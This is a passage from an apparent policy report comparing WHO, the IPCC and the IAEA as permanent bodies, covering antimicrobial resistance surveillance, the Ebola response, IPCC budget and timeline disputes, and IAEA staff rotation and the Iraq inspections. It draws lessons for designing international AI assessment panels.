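In 2014 WHO published *Antimicrobial resistance: global report on surveillance*, its first attempt to describe resistance worldwide. It had asked governments for data on nine combinations of a bacterium and a drug. 114 countries supplied data on at least one combination, but only 22 supplied data on all nine. Laboratories also differed in how they chose patients and samples. Thirteen years after the strategy, WHO could describe resistance in many places but could not tell how fast it was growing worldwide.

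The Assembly adopted a global action plan in May 2015 and asked each country to have its own plan within two years. WHO launched the Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) that October, with common rules for collecting and reporting results. Participation rose from 25 countries in 2016 to 104 in 2023. WHO could not report a trend until October 2025, when it said that resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40 per cent of the combinations of bacteria and antibiotics it tracked. About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant in 2023.

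WHO therefore kept its knowledge of the subject, its advice and some of its technical tools across those years. But it still had to build the common measurements and national commitments that would have shown whether anyone was following the advice. The problem was less lost knowledge than data WHO had not collected. If nobody had recorded comparable results in 2003, even the most experienced official could not supply them in 2015.

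The new system also depends on donors' decisions. Britain had supported laboratories and training in poorer countries through the Fleming Fund, a £265 million aid programme, but announced in July 2025 that it would close the fund. Countries that cannot pay for the testing themselves may stop reporting or send fewer results. A change in the global average could then reflect a change in which countries report as much as a change in bacterial resistance.

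In 2019, WHO gave antimicrobial resistance its own division at headquarters, headed by an assistant director-general. During the cuts of 2025, the agency reduced the division to a department under Yvan Hutin and placed it in a much larger division for health systems, according to *WHO in transition*, published by GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for health research. Yukiko Nakatani, who had led the old division and then the larger one, left for Japan's health ministry in August 2026. Sylvie Briand, the chief scientist, is filling in for her.

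Earmarked money has offset some of this loss. According to WHO (2025), the European Commission agreed in December 2025 to fund WHO's work on developing new antibiotics and expanding access to existing ones, so in this case the donor's conditions protected a neglected subject.

In May 2026 the members updated the action plan to cover the years to 2036 (WHO, *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance*, 2026). Many governments are still not paying for the work. Only about 10 per cent of national plans have adequate funding, according to a draft agreement quoted in *Governments Asked to Recommit to Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance at Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026). The weakness of the 2001 strategy has therefore persisted under a second one, even though WHO now has far better data to show it.

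### An evidence panel without experts

In 2019 a UN coordination group recommended an independent panel to assess the evidence on antimicrobial resistance. Governments did not agree until September 2024, when they invited WHO, the UN agencies for food and the environment, and the World Organisation for Animal Health to create the panel in 2025. They also asked the four organisations to use existing resources, according to the Quadripartite's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*, a page run by the organisations' joint secretariat.

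The agencies planned to launch the panel on 10 December 2025, according to Munoz Tellez's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (2025). In November 2026, Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026) still described the panel as due to be established "later this year". The agencies launched it almost a year late, on 7 December 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Abuja, but have yet to choose its members. Adebowale-Tambe reported that 30 experts will be selected through an open call, that work on setting up a secretariat in Nairobi should begin in early 2027, and that the agencies hope to hold the first plenary later that year. The experts' fields will range from human and animal health to economics, according to Dall's *New AMR scientific panel aims to turn evidence into action*.

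Governments agreed to create the UN AI Panel and the resistance panel in the same month of 2024, but the AI panel had published a report and a thematic brief before the resistance panel had any experts. Having four permanent parent agencies evidently did not make the resistance panel quick to set up. They had to agree with one another and consult all their members during a severe financial crisis, while AI had the attention of heads of government.

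The slower process may still leave the resistance panel better prepared for a change of members. At the launch, the agencies released founding documents that cover its procedures, its financing and how its scientific independence will be protected. Governments left much of this undecided for the AI panel. A year's delay also matters less when resistance rates change by a few percentage points in that time than when AI systems' time horizons may triple.

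### Ebola and the five months to August

The patience WHO showed in its work on drug resistance was of little use in the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when a delay of weeks mattered. The first known patient, a small child in Guinea, died in December 2013. WHO publicly reported the outbreak on 23 March 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned on 21 June that the epidemic was out of control, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, four and a half months after its first report. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then, and more than 11,000 had died by the end of the epidemic.

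Money was part of the explanation. After the 2008 financial crisis, WHO had cut its budget for responding to outbreaks and crises by about half, from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. Its members approved the smaller budget less than a year before the outbreak. WHO also dissolved its department for epidemic and pandemic response and divided the work among other departments. Experienced staff left, so although WHO kept its legal powers over outbreaks, it had fewer people who knew how to use them.

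Declaring an emergency mainly required a decision, so a lack of staff does not explain why WHO waited. WHO asked an independent panel, chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, to review the response. The panel found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. Its 2015 report concluded that WHO lacked both the capacity and the organisational culture for a full emergency response. It also blamed governments for being slow to build the outbreak defences they had promised and for holding down WHO's assessed contributions. A separate panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine also criticised WHO for failing to sound the alarm early enough.

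Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press in 2015 suggest that WHO also held back because senior officials, who had discussed a declaration in early June, worried that the affected countries might see it as a hostile act. Defenders of short terms would expect such caution from permanent officials. Some observers also thought WHO was wary because critics had accused it of exaggerating the 2009 influenza pandemic. If they were right, institutional memory made the agency slower.

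Permanence therefore helped WHO more with resistance than with Ebola. After 2001, WHO could wait ten years for governments to regain interest in resistance and still have something useful to offer. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, it needed money it could spend at once and officials willing to offend a member state, and it lacked both. If Christiano's three-year forecast is closer to the truth than Erdil's fourteen-year one, an AI agency would need that kind of money and those officials more than it would need permanence.

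WHO created a contingency fund for emergencies in 2015 and a unified emergencies programme a year later. Funding has remained a weak point. In March 2025, WHO's work to prepare countries for emergencies had 50 per cent of its approved funding, and its work to detect and respond to them quickly had 58 per cent. Think Global Health reported that financial support for the contingency fund then fell by more than 30 per cent in a year. On 17 May 2026, WHO declared an international emergency over a new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. Eight days later, Britain's representative told WHO's Executive Board that the emergencies programme did not have enough resources.

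## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: an open-ended mandate and a yearly budget

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has no end date either, but it spends only about $9 million a year, less than half a per cent of what WHO budgets for its regular programmes. Hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay. In late 2026 its 195 member governments nearly failed to approve a budget for 2027. The panel had savings but could not spend them without a budget that every government accepted, and some governments objected to proposals that suited a publication date they opposed.

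### A permanent panel with temporary parts

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988. That December, a General Assembly resolution asked it to assess the "magnitude, timing and potential environmental and socioeconomic impact of climate change", as Keating (2026) recalls in *Q&A*. The resolution set no end date. The panel reviews published studies and does no research of its own. Its three working groups cover climate science, the effects of climate change, and ways to cut emissions. Each group publishes a report, and a synthesis report then combines the three. The panel is now in its seventh such cycle.

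Only two parts of this structure are permanent.

| Part of the IPCC | Task | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Member governments | approve plans, budgets and summaries | no end date |
| Secretariat in Geneva | organises meetings and manages the money | no end date |
| Bureau of elected scientists | leads the scientific work | one assessment cycle |
| Technical support units, hosted and paid for by governments | assist the working groups | usually one assessment cycle |
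| Authors | write the reports | one report |
| Budget | permits spending from the trust fund | one year at a time |

The IPCC's mandate is open-ended, but many of its people change between reports. Among the authors chosen for its next report on cutting emissions, 59 per cent are new to the IPCC. Only nine of the 33 writers of the second Safety Report were newcomers, although that report has no permanent institutional home. However, the Safety Report's editions appeared a year apart, while the IPCC's appear about seven years apart, which allows more time for turnover. The IPCC secretariat has also changed heads. Abdalah Mokssit, who had led it since 2016, retired in 2026, Ko Barrett filled in, and by November Annett Möhner had taken over, in the middle of the budget crisis.

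Governments take part in the science as well as the administration. Experts review the first draft of a report, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone review the last. Delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, according to *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report from inside the closed meetings. Any government can object to a sentence, but the scientists must confirm that new wording agrees with the report's chapters, which governments accept without rewriting.

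The best-known dispute over this procedure took place in Berlin in 2014, when governments removed figures from the Summary for Policymakers. The figures grouped countries by income to show whose emissions had grown. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that the document had become a "Summary by Policymakers". The deleted material stayed in the full report, where ministers were less likely to see it. In return, the procedure commits governments to the summary, because they cannot easily dismiss a sentence they approved word by word as the opinion of foreign scientists.

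The panel keeps a good public record of the scientific part of this work. It publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, including more than 78,000 comments on the 2021 climate science report. Its record of what governments said to each other is much worse. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, delegates could not agree on the minutes of any of the three previous sessions. Germany and France wanted the minutes to identify speakers, but Saudi Arabia and India opposed this or thought it unnecessary. A historian who wants to know which country blocked what has to rely on the Bulletin, which the IPCC does not control.

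### The trust fund

All government contributions to the IPCC's trust fund are voluntary, and most of the money helps delegates and experts from poorer countries attend meetings. In a paper for its Bangkok session, the IPCC (2026) reported that it received 3.8 million Swiss francs in contributions in 2025 and spent 6.9 million, reducing the fund's balance from 17.8 million to 14.7 million.

The United States provided 30 per cent of all direct contributions between 1988 and mid-2025 but paid nothing in the first half of 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025). Losing that money left a gap of about $2 million a year. Five or six countries could fill it by paying less than half a million dollars each, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* (spring 2026). WMO, which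 hosts the secretariat, had also asked for 300,000 francs a year for administrative support it used to provide free. The secretariat saved a little by freezing a junior post.

The paper from Bangkok projected what would happen if yearly contributions stayed at 3.8 million francs.

| Spending plan, 2026–2029 | Total spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As budgeted, less the usual savings | 32.9 million | the fund runs out by the end of 2028 |
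| Significant cuts, with many meetings online | 26.2 million | 3.7 million left at the end of 2029 |
| Severe cuts, with every meeting online from 2027 and no translation | 17.4 million | 12.5 million left at the end of 2029 |

To finish the cycle as budgeted, the panel needed 5.8 million francs a year, 2 million more than it received in 2025. That figure includes enough to leave 5 million for an orderly closure, so the panel has worked out what it would cost to shut down even though its mandate is open-ended. But even on the most expensive plan for 2026, the fund would still have had almost 10 million francs at the end of the year.

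### Six failures to agree on a date

The seventh cycle began in July 2023. In January 2024, at a session in Istanbul, governments agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029 but could not settle when the three working group reports should come out. They tried again in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok. In the two previous cycles, governments had agreed on the work plan with little difficulty.

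They disagreed over whether the reports should be ready for the next "global stocktake", the review of collective progress on climate change that governments carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. It ends at a UN summit in November 2028, and most developed countries, small island states and many of the poorest countries wanted all three reports finished by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya were among those resisting, as Basu (2026) explains in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. They argued that a compressed schedule would overload small delegations, leave research gaps unfilled and favour scientists from rich countries. Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser". India considered the stocktake irrelevant to the IPCC, whose rules do not require it to align its reports with the stocktake.

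These arguments have some force, since a ministry with two climate specialists cannot review several thousand pages in a few months while preparing for a summit. But small island states, which often have even fewer specialists, mostly wanted the earlier date. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima session for the Quaker UN Office, told Carbon Brief that the objecting governments had "serious and genuine concerns" about fairness in climate modelling. She suspected that they were also using solvable problems of timing and capacity to hide other motives. Lisa Schipper, who helped write the previous IPCC assessment, called the refusal to set a deadline a tactic for playing down climate science.

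The yearly budget became important in Lima in October 2025. Governments could not agree on a work plan for the whole cycle, so they told the authors to carry on with the meetings listed in the budget for 2026. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had called planning in yearly steps the "worst option". The budget now largely determined which author meetings would take place, so it also affected when the reports could be published. Authors can finish in 2028 if they hold their last drafting meeting in 2027, but probably not if they have to wait until 2028 to hold it. Governments that disagreed about when the reports should appear therefore had a reason to argue over particular lines in the budget.

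In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia warned that postponing discussion of the timetable until the October session risked leaving the budget unapproved as well. This may have been a threat or an accurate forecast. The Saudi delegation wanted to discuss the timetable at once, but Skea had left it off the agenda because he saw no sign that anyone would compromise.

### Addis Ababa and the partial budget

At the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven proposed timetables to four, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

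| Option | Climate science | Effects and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

All four options scheduled the report on climate science for spring 2028, so governments were no longer far apart on its timing. They disagreed about the reports on damage and on cutting emissions, which bear most directly on who should do what. None of the options would have had those two reports ready before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, though options 1 and 4 would have had them ready for the November summit. Options 1 and 3 differed by only ten months on the last report, but if a report misses this stocktake, the next one is five years later.

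The session overran, and many delegations from small islands and the poorest countries had to leave. Skea then suspended it, as Varadhan (2026) reported in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*. Delegates had not agreed on a timetable or a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting describes the result as a "serious funding crisis".

Three days later, researchers writing the next assessment published an open letter, which Schleussner (2026) archived as *We will keep working*. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that they warned about both the money and the timetable. As volunteers, they could have gone on reading and drafting at their universities without a budget. But the secretariat would have had no authority to spend the trust fund on its daily work, panel sessions or in-person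 author meetings, as the Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained. Authors from countries with little research money, whom the slower timetable was supposed to help, would have been the first to drop out.

Governments resumed the session online from 1 December. More than 30 African countries had written beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said afterwards that fewer than ten had managed it. The cheapest plan in the secretariat's projections, which would keep the fund solvent by moving every meeting online, could exclude countries in the same way.

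Early on 4 December, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and postponed the decision on the timetable until a March session in Singapore. The budget was $11.7 million, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. The decision apparently lets work continue until Singapore but leaves later milestones open, according to an exchange between a journalist and a reader below Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called the IPCC's cheerful press release "misleading" because work could continue only under very difficult conditions. Skea had said in the spring that he felt no "existential angst" about the panel's finances, but in December, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session, he called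 the situation "existential" and the partial budget a "severe compromise".

Donor funding had changed little between those two statements, but the prospect of getting every government's consent to spend it had changed. The IPCC therefore had two separate problems. Contributions were slowly declining, which a few rich countries could reverse. Spending also required consensus, and more money would not have altered that rule.

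The stalemate also favoured the countries that wanted later publication. Skea had said in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on dates before the end of 2026. They did not, so those countries may get the delay they wanted without persuading the others. Supporters of an early date could have ended the dispute by giving way, but further delay made their preferred date harder to meet. Because the IPCC's mandate is open-ended, the damage was limited to one year's work. If the mandate had also needed renewal by consensus that winter, the same countries could have bargained over whether the panel should exist at all.

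### What six assessments made possible

The IPCC has assessed six times over 31 years whether people have changed the climate. The dates below are for its climate science reports, which come out before the synthesis reports.

| Year | Finding on human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | the warming is about the size that models predict, but natural variation could also explain it; clear detection is unlikely for a decade or more |
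| 1995 | "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" |
| 2001 | greenhouse gases *likely* caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
| 2007 | greenhouse gases *very likely* caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century |
| 2013 | human influence is *extremely likely* to have been the dominant cause of that warming |
| 2021 | it is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

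The words in italics have fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "extremely likely" at least 95 per cent. Between 2001 and 2013, the highest chance of error that authors allowed for this finding therefore fell from about one in three to one in twenty. Authors rate their confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This lets them distinguish a well-studied probability from one that nobody has had time to check.

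The IPCC's scales let a new author look up what a predecessor meant. Readers of the Safety Report had no such guide when "low-likelihood" became "modest-likelihood". However, the IPCC has adjusted the scales' limits and added terms, and it stated the 2021 finding as fact instead of using the likelihood scale. Readers also misunderstand the scales. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the IPCC intended, even with the definitions in front of them.

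The IPCC has also estimated the same quantities repeatedly. One is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The 1990 report put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The panel raised the lower limit to 2°C in 2007, returned it to 1.5°C in 2013 in light of new studies, and narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C in 2021. Because the panel estimated the same quantity each time, readers could see it revise the lower limit both up and down.

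It is harder to say how much of this required a permanent body. The range of 1.5 to 4.5°C came from a US National Academy of Sciences committee, led by Jule Charney, which met for one week in 1979 and defined a measure that others could still use 40 years later. The observations also came from outside the IPCC, including the carbon dioxide record that Charles David Keeling began in Hawaii in 1958. The IPCC's contribution was to reassess these quantities on a schedule, under written rules, regardless of who was in charge. A series of temporary panels could have done that if each had adopted its predecessor's definitions, but somebody would have had to make sure that it did.

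### Erring on the side of least drama

The IPCC began cautiously. In 1990, it expected clear detection of human influence on the climate to take a decade or more. Five years later, its next report found a "discernible" influence. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the sentence stating this finding at the approval session in Madrid, and delegates spent hours debating the word "discernible".

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), the historians Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists, whom sceptics had often accused of alarmism, tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed studies that compared forecasts with events, and found that important changes had happened faster than forecast more often than slower. Sea level, for example, had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, against an IPCC best estimate of 2 millimetres, according to a 2012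 comparison by Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues. The same comparison found that temperatures had closely followed the projections.

Brysse and colleagues attributed the pattern to habits scientists learn, such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. A researcher who values these will ask for more proof of a frightening result than of a mild one. This can happen without official censorship, and the researcher may not notice applying a stricter standard.

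In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. The upper figure fell mainly because the panel left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, which it could not yet model. The panel stated the omission openly, but someone who compared only the two ranges would have thought the danger had receded. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the search for numbers everyone could accept had hidden the uncertainty that mattered most to governments.

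The IPCC has also overestimated some changes. Its 1990 report projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked, but the actual rate over the next 20 years was closer to 0.2°C, partly because some emissions grew more slowly than assumed. The 2007 report from the working group on effects included a baseless claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the IPCC had to withdraw. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that overestimates occur but thought them less common than underestimates. Their sample was not random, so it suggests a plausible tendency to underestimate but can't be used to measure the size of that tendency.

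In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Florian Jehn and colleagues counted mentions of different levels of warming in IPCC reports and compared the counts with each level's probability. Warming of 3°C or more received much less attention than its probability would justify. In a second paper, in 2022, they found that the focus had moved further towards 2°C and below.

One reason is that governments asked for it. The Paris Agreement set goals of 1.5 and 2°C, and governments invited the IPCC to write a special report on the lower one. Counting mentions of temperatures also misses some discussion of extreme warming. For years researchers relied heavily on RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions that leads to more than 4°C of warming by 2100, so a paper could describe an extreme future without naming a temperature. Still, the result shows that member governments influenced the agenda without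 changing any of the scientific text, by asking for information about the outcomes they hoped for.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues, including the climate scientists Johan Rockström and Tim Lenton, called for research on how climate change could lead to a worldwide collapse of societies or even human extinction. They thought such outcomes unlikely but dangerously understudied. They wanted to know how warming might combine with war, famine and financial crises, and proposed that the IPCC write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

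Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers should neither understate nor overstate such risks. In their view, researchers had already focused too much on extremes by using RCP8.5, which looked increasingly implausible as clean energy became cheaper. They also worried about the effect of apocalyptic stories on public debate. Kemp and colleagues answered that a high-emissions scenario is not a study of catastrophe. A typical paper using RCP8.5 might calculate the loss of wheat yields, but not what governments with nuclear weapons would do if several harvests failed at once. They added that moderate emissions could still produce severe warming if the climate proved more sensitive than expected. Kemp and colleagues have the better case on the narrow question of what researchers had left out, since their critics mostly showed that high temperatures were well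 covered and said less about the social consequences.

The IPCC has partly accepted the criticism that it is too cautious. Its 2021 report on climate science discussed "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes systematically and warned that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100. For the current cycle, its working groups planned a joint expert meeting on tipping points, changes that become self-sustaining once they pass a threshold. The correction on sea level came late, 14 years and two cycles after the misleading range of 2007, but it is still useful because much of the damage will take place over centuries.

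The open-ended mandate probably did not cause the caution. Brysse and colleagues found the same tendency in forecasts of Arctic ozone loss, which the IPCC did not make. If the caution comes from how scientists are trained, a panel on three-year terms will be cautious too, because it recruits the same kind of people. Line-by-line approval is a more specific possible cause, but it applies to the summaries and cannot explain what authors leave out of their chapters.

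### An IPCC for AI

Politicians and executives have suggested a similar panel for AI since at least 2018, when Canada and France announced one modelled on the IPCC. It became the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for joint projects that produced no comparable assessment, and later merged into the OECD's work. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman (now Microsoft's AI chief), former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and several others proposed an international panel on AI safety, in which independent experts would regularly report what AI systems could do, what risks they posed and what was likely to come next. The UN AI Panel now does much of this, and governments do not approve its text.

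An AI body that fully copied the IPCC would be much too slow, since AI task horizons could grow a thousandfold or more in a single assessment cycle. Shortening the cycle is hard for an established body. A group of governments considered five-year cycles for the IPCC after 2017, so that reports would match the stocktakes, but deadlocked. The IPCC can issue special reports between its main ones, but the 2018 report on 1.5°C took about two and a half years from the decision to write it to its approval.

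Requiring consensus on the budget would be even riskier for an AI panel. If the UN AI Panel had followed the IPCC's rules, the United States, which opposed the panel, could have blocked its budget, and so could any other government that disliked a forthcoming report on its companies. The IPCC had completed six full assessments before it faced a dispute on this scale, and that record, which a new panel would lack, probably made governments more reluctant to be blamed for stopping it.

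Anyone can check a published temperature record, but AI companies decide how much outsiders learn about their most capable systems. The IPCC's method of reviewing published papers works less well when the most informative results are secret or come out as company announcements. The habit of asking for more proof of frightening results could also do more harm in AI, because an underestimate of the risk of losing control could not be corrected over centuries, as an underestimate of gradual sea-level rise can.

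Even without an open-ended mandate or a yearly budget, an AI panel could adopt the IPCC practices most worth copying. It could use defined terms for likelihood and confidence in its next report. It could estimate the same few quantities in every report, as the IPCC has done with climate sensitivity, and publish its reviewers' objections. It could require every report to include a chapter on the worst plausible outcomes, so future teams would not have to decide whether including one looked alarmist.

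## The International Atomic Energy Agency: permanent powers and rotating staff

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can send inspectors to collect its own evidence, whereas the IPCC has to work from what others publish. The IAEA is also the most secure of the nine bodies, at least on paper. Its 1957 founding treaty has no end date, its 180 members owe it yearly contributions, and no single government can close it. By contrast, Russia ended two UN investigations by vetoing their renewal.

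But the agency's rules require most of its professional staff to leave within about seven years of joining. In the 1980s, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq without noticing a secret weapons programme. In June 2026, the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August.

### Measurements that outlast a visit

The agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. They declare their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors measure the material and compare the results with the facility operator's records.

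Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If the seal on a drum of uranium is intact, an inspector can trust a measurement that a colleague made years earlier. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". It is a kind of institutional memory that does not depend on anyone staying in their job. If the record has a gap, inspectors have to measure again and may never learn what happened during it.

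In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It has its own laboratories near Vienna to analyse samples. In 2024 it spent about €164 million of its regular budget on verification, according to *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025). No AI body has comparable funding, equipment or rights to enter sites.

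### The seven-year rule

The agency's statute requires it to keep permanent staff "to a minimum". New professionals normally start on a three-year contract and can stay for at most seven years, according to IAEA's *Professional staff*, a page for job applicants. The agency's two main reasons are that member states get their experts back with new skills and that the agency gets a steady supply of people with recent experience.

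The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012), which reviews UN organisations from outside, also found that staff who come straight from a laboratory or nuclear plant are more likely to have the respect of the national experts they deal with. Rotation seemed to save money too. The agency estimated that employing two people for seven years each cost €76,000 less than employing one person for fourteen.

An estimate of that kind can hardly measure the value of what the departing person knew. The unit reported cases in which key staff had left without preparing information for their successors, which disrupted work, lost institutional memory and sometimes hurt the agency's reputation with its partners. It blamed poor handovers more than the rule. Most of the government representatives it met wanted to keep the rule, while most staff opposed it or wanted to reform it. Goldschmidt (2010), a former head of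 the agency's safeguards department, had been more worried, and called for a review of the three-year contracts and salaries to prevent a staffing crisis in specialties that private companies also wanted.

The rule has large exceptions. The agency's head, the Director General, may keep people until retirement if their work needs continuity. In 2011 about 40 per cent of professional staff had such long-term contracts, which was the informal ceiling. The share was 54 per cent in the safeguards department and 18 per cent in the departments for nuclear energy, science, safety and technical cooperation. The agency had evidently made most of its exceptions where it most needed long-serving staff. Fewer than 34 people, under 4 per cent of professional staff, left because of rotation that year.

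The ceiling could still produce odd results. The UN Joint Inspection Unit heard of a case in which the agency needed two equally competent people but gave only one a long-term contract, and the other had to leave.

The agency adopted a formal organisation-wide policy on managing knowledge only in 2012, 55 years after its foundation. IAEA's *Knowledge Management in the Department of Safeguards* describes the department's current procedure for planned departures. Staff first interview the person leaving to find out which knowledge the department must keep. They then decide who should receive it and how, for example through briefings, training or written notes, and later check whether the transfer worked. The department also keeps a file on each country with its declarations, inspection results and satellite images, so a new analyst does not have to start from a predecessor's recollections.

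Retirement and vacancies may now be bigger problems than rotation. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports 1,136 regular professional staff in June 2025. Of these, 277 will reach retirement age within seven years, and 83 were on their final fixed-term contract, though others on earlier contracts may also have to leave in that time. Another 199 posts were vacant, up from 144 two years before, partly because the agency had delayed recruitment to save money. When a post is left vacant, departing staff have no successor to brief.

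### Nine years of correct inspections in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed one of them in 1981, the Iraqi government secretly set out to enrich uranium for a bomb. Agency inspectors came about twice a year, counted the reactor fuel and correctly found that none was missing. But Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment elsewhere on the site, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

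The programme was the kind of slowly emerging risk that a permanent body should be good at tracking. Signs of it had also appeared outside Tuwaitha. In March 1990, for instance, British customs officers stopped a shipment to Iraq of electrical parts suitable for nuclear detonators. The agency did not systematically collect such information, and governments seldom shared their intelligence with it. It could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but had never done so. It also planned inspections largely by the amount of material a country had declared, so it spent much of its time on Canada, Japan and West Germany.

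The programme became known only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms allowed agency inspectors to go anywhere in the country, with help from a temporary UN commission that dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In June a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July.

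Loss of institutional memory does not explain this failure. The agency still knew well how to inspect declared fuel, but it also still assumed that a government wanting a bomb would divert material from a declared site instead of building a separate programme. Rotation did not correct the mistake. New inspectors arrived throughout the 1980s, but they received the same list of buildings as the people they replaced.

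### Six years to the Additional Protocol

The first reforms used powers the agency already had. In early 1992 its board, which now has 35 member governments, confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. The board also asked countries to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived.

North Korea had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites that might hold the resulting waste. North Korea refused, and the board reported it to the Security Council that April, less than two years after the discoveries in Iraq. The agency had learned to look for what a country had left out of its declaration, although this did not stop North Korea from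 testing a bomb in 2006.

Stronger powers took longer because governments had to agree to them. In 1993 the agency began redesigning its safeguards. From 1995 it took environmental samples at declared sites, such as wipes from walls and equipment, because enrichment leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up. In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their safeguards agreements. A country that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, which would have given them access to the buildings that mattered at Tuwaitha. The notice can be as short as two hours if they are already on the site.

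The protocol is voluntary, however, and Iraq could have declined it. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Brazil and Egypt are among those that have not. The IAEA's permanent staff can keep trying to persuade the rest for decades, but they cannot make a government sign. In 2025 the agency was still following a plan of action for persuading them, based on a resolution from 2000.

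### If governments had voted every year

With a yearly mandate, the agency would have needed six renewals between the discoveries of 1991 and the approval of the protocol in 1997. Assuming a 95 per cent chance of renewal at each vote, as earlier, it would have had a 74 per cent chance of winning all six. But the first vote would have come within months of an obvious failure. If the chance of renewal at that vote had been only 50 per cent, the chance of winning all six would have been 39 per cent.

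Governments would probably still have renewed the agency's mandate. They gave it more work in Iraq in April 1991 and did not take that work away when the size of the failure became clear. Even angry governments had little to gain from closing the only organisation with nuclear inspectors in many countries. But a country that disliked the proposed protocol might have made its support for renewal depend on a weaker text, much as opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons have done in Geneva.

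Closing the agency would also have meant losing its safeguards agreements, along with its staff and files. Many countries had already signed these agreements, and the protocol added to them. A successor would have had to renegotiate the basic right to inspect with each country before it could ask for anything more. This is the best argument for permanence in the Iraq case. But permanence also protected a method that did not work. A renewal vote in the 1980s might have prompted somebody to ask what inspectors were not seeing, though that seems unlikely, since the inspections kept producing good news.

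The investigation inside Iraq depended less on a permanent institution. The temporary UN commission, set up in 1991, had no established routine and pursued missiles and chemical weapons aggressively. The agency's team in Iraq relied on the same exceptional rights of access as the commission.

### Iran and questions that stayed open

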